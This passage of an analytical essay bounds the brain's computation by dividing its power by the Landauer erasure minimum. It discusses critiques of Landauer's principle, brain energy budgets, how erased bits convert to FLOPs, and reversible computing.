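Norton also denies that biased bits take less energy to erase. He argues that a molecule in a partitioned box is on one side or the other, and that not knowing which side adds no thermodynamic entropy. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) similarly objects that standard derivations treat stored data as if heat had already scrambled it. Norton adds that sliding the partition is not a single procedure, because the gas pushes it along from one side and resists it from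 the other, so the two cases need different machinery. He concludes that every reset takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, however biased the bit is. The evidence on this point favours his opponents. *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (2017) reports measurements that agree with the entropy formula he rejects.

Maroney's criticism is milder. He accepts Landauer's result for erasure but thinks later writers wrongly generalized it into a link between logical and thermodynamic irreversibility. In *Generalising Landauer's Principle* he derived a version that refers to neither kind of irreversibility. In *Landauer's erasure principle in non-equilibrium systems* (Maroney, 2011), he showed that it still holds out of equilibrium. The brain is a non-equilibrium system, so this extension matters more to the limit method than his criticism does.

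The limit method assumes only that erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. If Norton is right about fluctuations, each erasure takes more energy, so the brain can perform fewer of them. At 3 kT each, 20 watts would allow about 1.6×10^21 erasures per second, a quarter of the upper bound. If he is right about biased bits, the brain cannot save energy by resetting them. Either way, 7×10^21 erasures per second remains a valid upper bound.

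Only a way to erase a bit with less than kT ln 2 of energy would threaten premise 2, and Norton's analysis does not provide one. For "strong" erasure, which leaves no trace of the old data in the surroundings, he finds a minimum of kT ln 2. He finds no minimum for "weak" erasure, in which the surroundings end up in a different state depending on the old data. His example is to turn the box on its end, so that left and right become top and bottom. The molecule's height then reveals the bit, instead of its horizontal position. This moves the data without destroying it, so a device that relied on it would need a constant supply of blank places to put old data. Blood cannot provide them without energy use, because it reaches the brain at body temperature with its molecules already in random motion.

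## The brain's energy budget and the most bits it could erase

Premise 1 gives the power available to the brain for erasing bits. Physiologists agree on the brain's total power to within a factor of two, but they agree much less on how much of it goes into processing information. The narrowest definition of computation lowers the upper bound on bits erased by a factor of 200.

### Measuring the brain's power

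The brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen. It stores very little fuel, so the rate at which it takes glucose and oxygen from the blood shows how much power it uses. Researchers can measure this rate by multiplying blood flow by the difference in glucose or oxygen concentration between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it.

Researchers measure how much glucose each brain region uses by injecting a radioactive substance that cells absorb like glucose but cannot fully break down. It builds up fastest where glucose use is highest, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects its decay. As Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) point out in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, this shows only the first steps of glucose metabolism, not how much of the sugar the cells then burn with oxygen.

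Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a median glucose consumption of 77 milligrams per minute for the brains of young adults. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15,600 joules, so the brain uses 20 watts, about a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. Other estimates are about 17 watts (Jamadar and colleagues), 15 to 20 watts (*The blood-brain barrier*), and 10 to 20 watts (*Information Thermodynamics*).

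Part of this spread comes from counting energy at different stages. Cells use the energy of glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, and lose some of that energy as heat. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* counts only the energy that reaches ATP. It assumes 32 ATP molecules per glucose molecule and 0.4 electron volts per ATP, which gives 9.6 watts for the brain and 4.4 watts for the cortex. For ATP, 0.4 electron volts is low, and at the more usual 25 kT the same molecules would supply the brain with about 16 watts. An upper bound should use the full 20 watts, which includes the energy lost as heat in making ATP.

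### The small cost of mental effort

Concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 percent, or one watt, according to Jamadar and colleagues. *The restless brain* credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with first observing, more than half a century ago, that tasks make little difference. Energy use within a region can change much more. Lennie reports that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 percent when a person goes from darkness to watching a rich, flickering pattern. But these increases occur in a small part of the brain, and some other regions become less active during a task.

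A brain working on a set task uses one watt more than a brain at rest, but a resting brain also processes information, for example by strengthening memories. The 3×10^20 erasures per second that one watt allows are therefore not a ceiling on thinking. The background activity may also help with the task itself. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that neurons kept partly active can respond quickly for little extra energy, whereas a nearly silent brain would be slow to start. A person solving a problem may therefore rely on much of the energy that the brain was already using.

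### Where the energy goes

Neurons use much of their energy to move ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A pump in the cell membrane uses ATP to push sodium ions out and pull potassium ions in. Some ions always leak back, so even when the cell isn't signaling, the pump has to keep running to maintain the resting potential, the steady voltage across the membrane. Spikes and incoming signals at synapses let in more sodium, which the pump must remove. Cells also need energy for housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and fats.

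In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how much ATP each kind of signalling event uses and multiplied this by how often the event happens. They did this for rat grey matter, the tissue that contains cell bodies and most synapses, and assumed that each neuron fires four times a second. *Synapses* gives their results as 47 percent of the total for spikes, 34 percent for the currents that signals cause in receiving cells, 13 percent for resting potentials and 6 percent for recycling neurotransmitters and moving calcium.

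The figure for spikes was too high because it relied on measurements from the giant axons of squid, where the sodium and potassium channels are open together for longer. The two flows partly cancel, so the cell has to pump out more sodium for the same spike. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the sodium that enters during a spike at only 25 percent above the theoretical minimum. Julia Harris, Attwell and a colleague later revised the budget, and synapses now appear to use the most energy. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives the revised shares as about 50 percent for currents in receiving cells, 22 percent for spikes and 20 percent for resting potentials. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* adds that the early calculations probably also underestimated how often synapses release neurotransmitter.

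White matter, the bundles of axons that connect distant regions, uses 18 percent of its energy for signalling, compared with 70 percent in grey matter, according to Jamadar and colleagues. They attribute 58 percent of white matter's energy use to maintaining resting potentials.

Lennie adapted the 2001 figures to the human cortex, where neurons are larger and tissue uses about a third as much glucose per gram as in rats. Drugs that stop the ion pump cut energy use by about half, so he assigned half the total to pumping. Maintaining resting potentials used most of that half, 28 percent of the total in neurons and 10 percent in glia, the brain's other main type of cell. This left only 13 percent of the total for pumping ions back after spikes, both in the neurons that fired and in the cells receiving their signals. That would let the average neuron fire about once every six seconds. His estimate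 of the energy used per spike relied on the squid-based figures, so the true rate could be higher.

Estimates of the share of the brain's energy that goes to signalling vary. *The restless brain* gives 60 to 80 percent for the whole brain, with a warning to treat the estimate cautiously. Laughlin told Richardson (2019), in *Ask an Expert*, that in the cortex of mice about a quarter of the energy keeps cells alive and the rest goes to signalling. But Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say that only about half the brain's energy is directly related to information processing. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. For example, Attwell and Laughlin included resting potentials in their signalling budget, while Jamadar and colleagues leave them out.

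To find out how the brain uses the remaining energy, Engl and colleagues blocked one housekeeping process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the change in oxygen use. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein fibre that give cells their shape accounted for 25 and 22 percent of the slices' oxygen use, making fats for 18 percent, and making proteins for little. These shares would probably be smaller in a living adult brain, which signals more and grows less.

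At the low end of the 60 to 80 percent range, signalling uses about 12 of the brain's 20 watts. Most useful operations probably draw on this part, but the boundary between signalling and housekeeping isn't strict. For example, protein fibres that count as housekeeping help synapses change shape as people learn.

### Levy and Calvert's audit

William Levy and Victoria Calvert counted energy more narrowly, separating what the cortex uses to compute from what it uses to communicate. Balasubramanian (2021) explains the distinction in *Brain power*, a commentary on their work. Communication moves information from one place to another without changing it, as when the optic nerve carries signals from the eye. Computation turns inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as making an estimate or prediction from the signals it receives and expressing the result in the time between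 its spikes.

By this definition, sending a spike along an axon and releasing neurotransmitter are both communication. Computation happens in between, as the receiving neuron combines its inputs until it fires. Their audit in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021) found that the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP energy for computation and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, for long-distance communication. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to other regions, to other work in the cortex, or into heat when cells make ATP.

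Levy and Calvert chose the definition because it let them calculate how a neuron could process the most information for the energy it uses. They used the two energy figures to predict how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire. Their two predictions, 2,500 and 2,000, are close, which gives their model some support. But a model could predict that number well even if other definitions of computation were also reasonable.

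Their figures have also changed as they refined the method. An earlier version of the audit, Levy and Calvert's *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at more than 20 times that. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had used another definition, by which communication took 99.998 percent of a neuron's energy, or about 50,000 times as much as computation. Harris's budget allows a higher figure for computation. If the cortex uses 4.4 watts of ATP energy and half of it goes to currents in receiving cells, counting all those currents as computation would give about 2 watts.

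A more basic objection is that the boundary between communication and computation depends on the size of the computing unit. Balasubramanian describes a cortical area as a network of neurons that together compute the area's function. Signals between those neurons are communication if the unit is a single cell, but they are also steps in the area's computation, because they supply the inputs that each neuron combines.

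Computer chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2×10^-14 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. A count of FLOP/s includes the addition but not the fetching. This is an argument for using the 0.1 watts, since Carlsmith's definition of matching the brain already assumes that the computer can move its data.

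The 0.1 watts shows how low the upper bound could be, but it is not a safe upper bound, because parts of the brain that communicate may also discard information. An axon has to return to its resting state after every spike, and a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. If either process does something useful for thought, a computer may have to reproduce its effect, and the bound should include the energy it uses. The audit also covers only the cortex, which by Lennie's count contains 19 billion of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons.

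### Working out the ceiling

Each upper bound in the table is a power divided by the Landauer minimum at body temperature, 2.97×10^-21 joules per bit. The first row gives the familiar figure of about 7×10^21 bits per second, and the other rows show how it changes depending on which energy use is counted.

| Energy counted | Power (watts) | Most bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, high estimate | 20 | 6.7×10^21 |
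| Whole brain, Jamadar and colleagues | 17 | 5.7×10^21 |
| Signalling only, at 60 percent of 20 watts | 12 | 4.0×10^21 |
| Whole brain, low estimate | 10 | 3.4×10^21 |
| Communication in the cortex, Levy and Calvert | 3.5 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Computation in the cortex, Levy and Calvert | 0.1 | 3.4×10^19 |

Uncertainty about the brain's total power, or about how much of it goes to signalling, changes the upper bound on bit erasures by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the disagreements about how much computation the brain's work requires. Only the distinction between computation and communication changes the bound substantially.

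Sandberg's higher ceiling, 1.6×10^22, uses a value for the Landauer minimum that would be correct at about 136 kelvin, far colder than the brain. The error also affects his figures for the brain's parts. Assuming 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, he allows each synapse 20 million operations per second. The correct Landauer minimum gives about 8 million.

Sandberg compares this limit with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes in detail how ion channels produce a spike. Simulating one compartment of a neuron with this model takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. If every synapse counted as a compartment, Sandberg's limit would allow 16.6 bit erasures per FLOP, while the correct limit would allow seven. A computer that erased even a few digits of each number it processed would need more than 20 watts to run the simulation at body temperature.

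The blood that absorbs the brain's heat stays close to body temperature. Sandberg gives its flow as 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute. Carrying away 20 watts warms that much blood by 0.3 to 0.4 degrees, which changes the Landauer minimum by about a tenth of a percent. Even if the brain could release its entropy directly into air at 20°C, the maximum number of bits it could erase would rise by only 6 percent.

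### What a rigorous calculation would need

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Carlsmith asks Wolpert whether dividing the brain's power by kT ln 2 is legitimate. Wolpert accepts the calculation as a first-pass upper bound on erasures. He says that a physics journal would not publish it but a popular science journal might, and that a rigorous version would take a large research project.

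His main concern is that Landauer's principle applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a computation, whereas the brain is an open system in a non-equilibrium steady state. Energy and information keep flowing through it, and it performs many computations at once while its total entropy stays roughly constant, so every drop in entropy must come with a rise elsewhere. A rigorous calculation would have to include the rises too, because the brain might recover some energy from them, as the slowly expanding one-molecule gas does.

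Open Philanthropy's notes describe a simplified case in which the ceiling does hold. Suppose the brain performs one computation at a time. New input raises its entropy, and the computation lowers it again. If each computation took in 100 random bits and reduced them to one, it would erase 99 bits and use at least 2.9×10^-19 joules. On 20 watts, the brain could do this at most 6.8×10^19 times a second, which again comes to 6.7×10^21 bit erasures per second. The real brain performs many computations at once, and they affect each other.

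Wolpert also mentions correlations between distant bits. Neurons in different regions may carry the same information, like the two memory cells that always have the same value. Such correlations make it harder to convert a number of erased bits into a number of physical events, but they don't let the brain erase more bits of uncertainty with the same energy.

His remaining caveat is that the brain has several heat baths, meaning surroundings that absorb heat under different conditions, while Landauer's original formula assumes one. If the baths differ only in temperature, a difference of one degree changes the minimum energy for erasing a bit by only 0.3 percent.

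A proper calculation would require researchers to specify which physical states of the brain represent different information, how likely each state is, and how the states of different parts depend on one another. They would then have to track how each step changes those probabilities and where its heat goes. Wolpert says scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes, so nobody can yet supply most of this. Forecasters can use the simple division now because it doesn't require this information. Wolpert thinks its result is already a serious problem for anyone who believes that replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s.

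## From erased bits to floating point operations

The erasure ceiling is in bits, but forecasters need a figure in FLOP/s. The conversion is easy for a computer because engineers know how many bits its arithmetic erases. It requires premises 3 and 4 for the brain, and most of the arguments from physicists support only premise 3.

### An ideal computer on 20 watts

A computer that runs on 20 watts at 310 kelvin and wastes no energy would erase the maximum of 6.7×10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erased one bit, the computer could do about 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

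An ordinary FLOP erases more than one bit. It takes in two n-bit numbers and produces one, so unless the computer stores extra information about the inputs, it erases n of the original 2n bits. An 8-bit FLOP therefore erases 8 bits, which limits the computer to 8.4×10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^21. The calculation assumes that every pair of inputs is equally likely. If the inputs are more predictable, the computer erases less information, as it does with biased bits.

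The steps inside a FLOP erase bits too. Hänninen, Takala and Lent (2011), in *Irreversible Bit Erasures in Binary Multipliers*, counted these erasures in circuits that multiply whole numbers. The circuits were designed for quantum-dot cellular automata, a proposed transistor-free technology. Their most efficient design, the array multiplier, works like long multiplication. To multiply two n-bit numbers, it multiplies each binary digit of one by each digit of the other and adds up the n² products. An AND gate forms each product and erases up to two bits. Adding the product to the running total takes three more gates, which also erase up to two bits each. The total is up to 8n² bits, or 512 for 8-bit numbers. Dividing 6.7×10^21 bit erasures per second by 512 gives 1.3×10^19, the source of Carlsmith's lowest figure of about 10^19 operations per second.

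The figure of 512 is a worst case, and the average is somewhat lower. For example, an AND gate with random inputs takes in two bits and outputs 0.81 bits of information on average, so it loses 1.19 bits.

Multiplication itself loses far fewer bits than the circuit does. The exact product of two 8-bit numbers can have 16 bits, and most products come from only a few pairs of inputs, though zero comes from 511. Hänninen and colleagues calculate that nine extra bits are always enough to recover the inputs from the product, or about five if the circuit handles zeros separately. The other 500 or so erasures happen because the circuit discards its intermediate results, and a better design could avoid some of them. *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013) simulated a transistor multiplier that recovers some of its signal energy,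 and found considerable potential for reducing erasures.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) offers a partial check on the 512. It lists 33 to 384 logic gates for different 8-bit multipliers and 1,077 to 6,144 for 32-bit ones, with a minimum energy of kT ln 2 per gate. The largest 8-bit count would allow 1.8×10^19 multiplications per second, close to the array multiplier's limit. The smallest, 33 gates, is hard to believe because the paper lists only 168 transistors for that multiplier, whereas Carlsmith cites about 3,000 for an 8-bit digital multiplication.

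The table shows how much the choice of circuit and precision matters.

| What each operation erases | Bits erased | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| A single bit | 1 | 6.7×10^21 |
| As many bits as one 8-bit input | 8 | 8.4×10^20 |
| 8-bit array multiplier, worst case | 512 | 1.3×10^19 |
| 8-bit radix-4 multiplier (a more complex design), worst case | 2,350 | 2.9×10^18 |
| 32-bit array multiplier, worst case | 8,192 | 8.2×10^17 |

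All these multipliers handle whole numbers. A floating point multiplication multiplies only the significant digits and adds the exponents, so an 8-bit version needs a smaller multiplier and may erase fewer than 512 bits.

The multiplier figures also apply only to digital circuits. An analog circuit can multiply two currents to 8-bit precision with four to eight transistors. The network in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* multiplies two numbers by combining beams of light on a detector. The paper calculates that each multiplication could use slightly less than 10^-19 joules, about the minimum for a digital multiplier with 33 gates. At that energy, 20 watts would allow more than 2×10^20 multiplications per second, over ten times the array multiplier's limit. Carlsmith gives the 10^19 figure little weight because analog devices may be much more efficient.

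### Bricks, mortar and steel

Nobody knows whether the brain performs anything like a standard FLOP. Carlsmith explains why this matters with another version of his bridge comparison. Suppose each brick takes a pound of mortar, and an existing bridge contains no more than 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build one like it. If it is steel, the amount of mortar doesn't limit the amount of steel, and replacing all the steel could take far more than 100,000 bricks.

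In this comparison, bricks stand for FLOPs, mortar for erased bits, and steel for whatever operations the brain uses. Premise 3 could fail if a piece of steel needed less than a pound of mortar, and premise 4 would fail if one piece did the work of many bricks.

A computation can also need many steps without having to erase anything. Carlsmith's example, which he credits to the philosopher of physics David Wallace, is finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given number. Multiplying the two primes gives the original number again, as 3 and 5 give 15, so the output always determines the input. But a computer that tried every possible divisor of a 20-digit number might need ten billion divisions. So there is no limit in principle to how many FLOP a computation can need for each bit it has to erase.

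Jess Riedel uses factoring to argue the other way in Open Philanthropy's notes of its discussions with him. Factoring a number takes far more operations than the number has digits, so a machine that uses ordinary irreversible operations must erase a very large number of bits. Both points are correct. How many bits a machine erases depends on whether it discards its intermediate results, and reversible computing could in theory avoid nearly all of these erasures. Bounding the brain's computation with the limit method therefore requires evidence about the steps the brain uses as well as the tasks it performs.

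### Arguments for an erasure per operation

The limit method works if the FLOP/s needed to match the brain are no more than the bits it erases per second. Riedel and Jared Kaplan, a physicist then at Johns Hopkins University, both expected this and gave several reasons.

One of Riedel's reasons comes from perception. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry information about it to the eye. The brain has to reduce this information to a simple decision, such as whether to dodge left or right, and throw out nearly everything else.

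This argument shows that the brain erases bits, but not that each operation erases one. The number of sensory bits discarded is also fairly small. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a retina receives 36 gigabits per second and sends on 20 megabits. Erasing all the input to both eyes would take about 2×10^-10 watts. If the brain erased nothing else and performed 10^15 useful operations per second, it would perform more than 10,000 operations for each bit erased. Riedel also says that most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate results than for inputs and outputs. If so, discarded sensory data is only a small part of what the brain erases.

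Kaplan's argument supports premise 3 more directly. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he expects computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they seldom do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. His reasoning rests on the basic operations that are possible with small amounts of information. Any gate that turns two random, independent bits into one loses at least one bit on average, unless the machine keeps a copy of the gate's inputs. Kaplan allows for exceptions, such as complicated transformations of an image that preserve all its information, but he expects them to raise the computation needed by only a small factor.

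Signals in the brain are not random bits, however. A neuron that fires once a second on average has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing in any particular millisecond. By the formula for biased bits, learning whether it fired gives only 0.011 bits of information. If a useful operation means checking one synapse for one millisecond, it therefore erases about a hundredth of a bit, far less than Kaplan expects. If it instead means responding to a spike, there are 1,000 times fewer operations and each can erase up to about 11 bits.

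Counting spikes seems more reasonable, because a computer can skip the moments when nothing happens. Even if it used one FLOP per synapse every millisecond, it would need only 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. In that case the erasure argument for premise 3 would fail, but the limit method's conclusion would still be true.

Kaplan adds that a system performing many operations per erased bit would be close to thermodynamically reversible, and he thinks the brain is not. But a system can erase very little and still waste a lot of energy, as an ordinary chip does when it performs a series of NOT operations. The brain's energy use per operation is better evidence for premise 3 than Kaplan's argument.

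Riedel also notes that human software constantly erases bits, apart from some reversible procedures such as Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies. But programmers have had little reason to avoid erasure because, as Riedel says, saving the Landauer minimum isn't worth the trouble on hardware that uses thousands of kT per operation. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Carlsmith that if evolution had access to useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start. Programmers' habits are therefore weak evidence for premise 3, unless the brain's hardware is similarly wasteful.

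Models of neurons provide some further support. In most of them, the voltage across a neuron's membrane resets after each spike. If the voltage carries information that the brain uses, each reset erases some of it. Carlsmith notes that this would be true under many theories of how the brain computes.

The ceiling can also count against particular theories. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues used an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model neuron. Carlsmith estimates that running the network takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain did the same arithmetic with ordinary 8-bit FLOPs, each would erase 8×10^10 bits per second, while the ceiling allows each of 10^11 neurons about 6.7×10^10. Neurons must therefore get the same result in some other way, perhaps with much less computation.

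Relying on such models gives up part of the limit method's advantage, though, because someone who already knows how neurons compute can count the necessary FLOP directly.

### Information loss in chaotic networks

Sandberg used the mathematics of chaos to try to estimate how much information the brain loses. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two networks that start in almost the same state soon behave differently. An observer who knows a network's state only approximately therefore becomes less certain of it over time, losing one bit of information each time the range of possible states doubles.

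Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, calculated this loss for simulated networks of thousands of "theta neurons", a simple mathematical model of a spiking cell. They found the networks' Lyapunov exponents λ_i, which are the rates at which small differences grow or shrink in each direction. The rate of information loss is the sum of the positive exponents,

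H = Σ λ_i, for λ_i > 0.

Sandberg estimates that the brain erases about one bit per neuron per spike. For 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second, this gives 10^11 bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate would take at least 3×10^-10 watts, about a 70-billionth of the brain's power. He suggests that each spike may correspond to roughly one irreversible yes/no decision, but calls the result a very weak lower bound on energy use.

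The calculation measures how quickly predictions about a network become useless, which is different from erasure. Erasure turns different states into the same state, and a chaotic system can make similar states diverge without doing that. The baker's map, a standard example from mathematics, stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the halves. Small horizontal differences double at every step, so an observer's prediction loses one bit of precision per step. But each step is exactly reversible, so the map erases nothing.

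A working brain must remove some of the uncertainty that noise and chaos create, so 10^11 bits per second may be a rough minimum for its erasures. If the brain erased only that many bits, the erasure argument for premise 3 would fail. Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second, which would be 100 to 10,000 spikes for every bit erased.

The figure also depends on the model. Earlier studies of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a different simple model, found no positive exponents, which would make the loss zero. Monteforte and Wolf attribute the difference to how spikes begin in the theta neuron model. They studied how long spike patterns could preserve information about a stimulus and concluded that chaos would soon destroy it, because neurons in sensory areas also carry only about one bit per spike.

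*Information Entropy Production of Spatio-Temporal Maximum Entropy Distributions* (2015) uses "entropy production" for another property of spike trains, how much their statistics would change if time ran backwards. Neither quantity is a count of erased bits.

### Logic operations and FLOPs

The evidence for erasure does not support premise 4, that one FLOP is enough to replace one of the brain's useful operations. Riedel thinks it very unlikely that more than one FLOP is needed for each bit the brain erases, but he assumes that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. He gives a small probability to this assumption being false, and would be shocked if it were. The assumption is close to premise 4 itself, so his view adds little independent support.

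A better reason to accept premise 4 is that a FLOP is a large operation. Riedel suggests counting simple logic operations instead, which are more basic and more directly connected to erased bits. If the brain's useful operations are about as simple as logic gates, one FLOP can replace each of them. For example, multiplying two numbers that are each 0 or 1 computes AND, and subtracting such a number from 1 computes NOT. A 32-bit multiplication takes more than 1,000 gates, so using one to replace a single AND wastes nearly all its capacity.

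Counting logic operations could therefore lower the bound considerably. At 1,077 gates per 32-bit multiplication, 7×10^21 logic operations amount to only about 6×10^18 multiplications. But a computer could match the brain with that many multiplications only if the brain's logic operations could be grouped into multiplications. One FLOP per logic operation is enough whatever the brain computes, so 7×10^21 FLOP/s is the safer figure. Keeping FLOP/s is also practical because forecasters usually measure AI hardware and training that way. But the unit is imprecise, because FLOPs can use numbers of different lengths. By the 8n² formula, a 32-bit multiplication erases 64 times as many bits as a 4-bit one.

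Premise 4 is less secure if the brain's operations are more complicated than logic gates. Some analog operations cause no difficulty, such as a wire adding two currents, which a computer can replace with one FLOP. But a chemical reaction with many interacting parts might take many FLOP, because the computer would have to calculate it in small steps.

Kaplan doubts that neurons do large amounts of such hidden computation. Neurons differ little between species, and he finds it implausible that those of simple animals compute a great deal internally. Supporters of the idea would have to explain when this ability evolved. His argument makes hidden computation less likely but does not exclude it, since complicated machinery could have evolved early and survived in every species. He considers the erasure ceiling a very loose bound, like capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential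 election at the world's population, but still a useful reply to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

Another approach measures what a system achieves with its energy instead of counting its operations. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures in bits per joule. One is how much a system learns about the structure of its environment, and the other is how much control its actions give it over what it later observes. For a system that reuses its memory, Landauer's principle sets a natural scale of about 3.5×10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. Multiplying the corresponding figure at body temperature by the brain's 20 watts gives the same erasure ceiling as before.

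Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example compares two language models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger model predicts text better, saving 4.5×10^8 bits over a billion tokens (words or parts of words), and took about 4.4×10^9 more joules to train, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule. Testing on two billion tokens would double this figure, and they stress that such figures are comparable only under the same conventions. The extra training took about 10^21 FLOP, or more than two trillion for each bit saved. A bit saved through training is therefore very different from a bit erased in a single operation, and these measures cannot be used to convert the erasure ceiling into FLOP/s.

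## Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits

In theory, a computer can carry out any computation in logically reversible steps and erase almost no bits. On hardware that wasted little energy, it could then perform far more operations per second than its power divided by kT ln 2. This possibility is the main gap in premise 3.

### The AND gate and the Toffoli gate

An AND gate with random inputs takes in two bits and loses 1.19 of them, because its output is 1 a quarter of the time and so carries 0.81 bits. Erasing 1.19 bits at body temperature takes at least 3.5×10^-21 joules.

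The Toffoli gate computes AND without losing information. It takes three inputs, a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b. Applying the gate again restores c, so the machine can always recover the original inputs. DeBenedictis (2026) notes in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that physics sets no minimum dissipation for such a gate.

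A Toffoli gate keeps its inputs, a and b, in memory and needs a blank cell for its answer. A program that replaced every AND with a Toffoli gate would gradually fill its memory with old data, and erasing that data would take the energy that the gates had saved.

### Bennett's procedure

Charles Bennett found a way to clear the old data without erasing it. Suppose a machine must compute whether a, b and c are all 1. One Toffoli gate writes a AND b into a blank cell w, and another writes w AND c into a blank cell r. The answer is now in r, so the machine no longer needs w. Since a and b are still in memory, it can repeat the first gate, which returns w to 0 whether it held 0 or 1.

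Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, extended this to any program:

1. The machine runs the program forwards. At each step it saves whatever information that step would normally discard.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. This is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy would make the memory blank again.
3. It undoes every step of the program in reverse order, using the saved information. The workspace ends up as it started, and the machine is left with the input and the copied answer.

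The copy is necessary because running the program backwards also undoes the original answer. The procedure takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary program, plus the copying. Its main drawback is that the memory it needs for the saved information grows with the number of steps the program runs. A chip that did 10^14 FLOP/s and saved 8 bits for each FLOP would fill 100 terabytes every second.

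Bennett reduced this requirement in a 1989 paper, *Time/Space Trade-Offs for Reversible Computation*. The machine divides the program into segments and cleans up after each one, keeping only a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state at the end of the segment. It clears old checkpoints by rerunning the segments that produced them. It treats groups of segments, and groups of those groups, in the same way. For a program that takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, Bennett proved that a reversible machine can do the same work in time proportional to T^(1+ε) with memory proportional to S log T, where ε is any fixed number above zero. It can also keep the time proportional to T if it has memory proportional to S × T^ε. In both cases, the constants of proportionality grow quickly as ε gets smaller.

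Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, give formulas for the trade-off. With k segments in a group and h levels of grouping, the machine needs (2k − 1)^h segment runs, counting both forward and backward runs, to complete k^h segments. It also needs room for h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. The table applies these formulas to a program of about a million segments. The slowdown does not include the extra work of cleaning up within each segment.

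| Levels of grouping | Segments per group | Checkpoints in memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 298 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 55 | 47 |
| 20 | 2 | 21 | 3,300 |

The method in the 1989 paper makes a program about two to three times slower on a machine with plenty of memory, and the slowdown can be worse with less memory. Jess Riedel told Open Philanthropy that two to three times was the worst case, with only a modest overhead in memory, but the method can't achieve both at once. As programs get longer, the slowdown at a fixed number of levels stays bounded only because the memory keeps growing. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* proves that no method of this general type can simulate more steps with the same amount of extra memory. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon,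 Doty and colleagues, 2026), it is still an open problem whether some other method could keep both time and memory within a constant factor of the original.

A large overhead would make reversible computing less of a problem for the limit method. If the brain computed reversibly, many of its operations would only clear away intermediate results. An ordinary computer can erase those results, so it would not have to reproduce the operations that clear them. If the slowdown were 47, an ordinary computer could do the same work with about a fiftieth as many operations.

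### What a reusable machine has to erase

David Wolpert does not think reversible computing gets around Landauer's principle. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, he argues that a reversible computer has to store enough information to undo its work, and that it has to erase that information and the old input before it can be reused, which cancels the energy savings. He adds that statistical physicists today mostly ignore the subject because they regard it as a non-starter.

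Bennett's procedure answers the part of this objection that concerns stored history, because running the computation backwards returns the cells holding that history to their starting state without erasing them. But the input remains, and a machine that receives a constant stream of new inputs has to store them somewhere. Condon, Wolpert and colleagues note that reversible methods turn an input x into the pair of x and the answer, and that a machine that keeps overwriting old values of x must spend energy to erase them.

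This objection is decisive for a single AND. After a Toffoli gate acts, the machine holds a, b and the answer. Clearing a and b when the answer is known loses 1.19 bits, as many as an ordinary AND gate loses.

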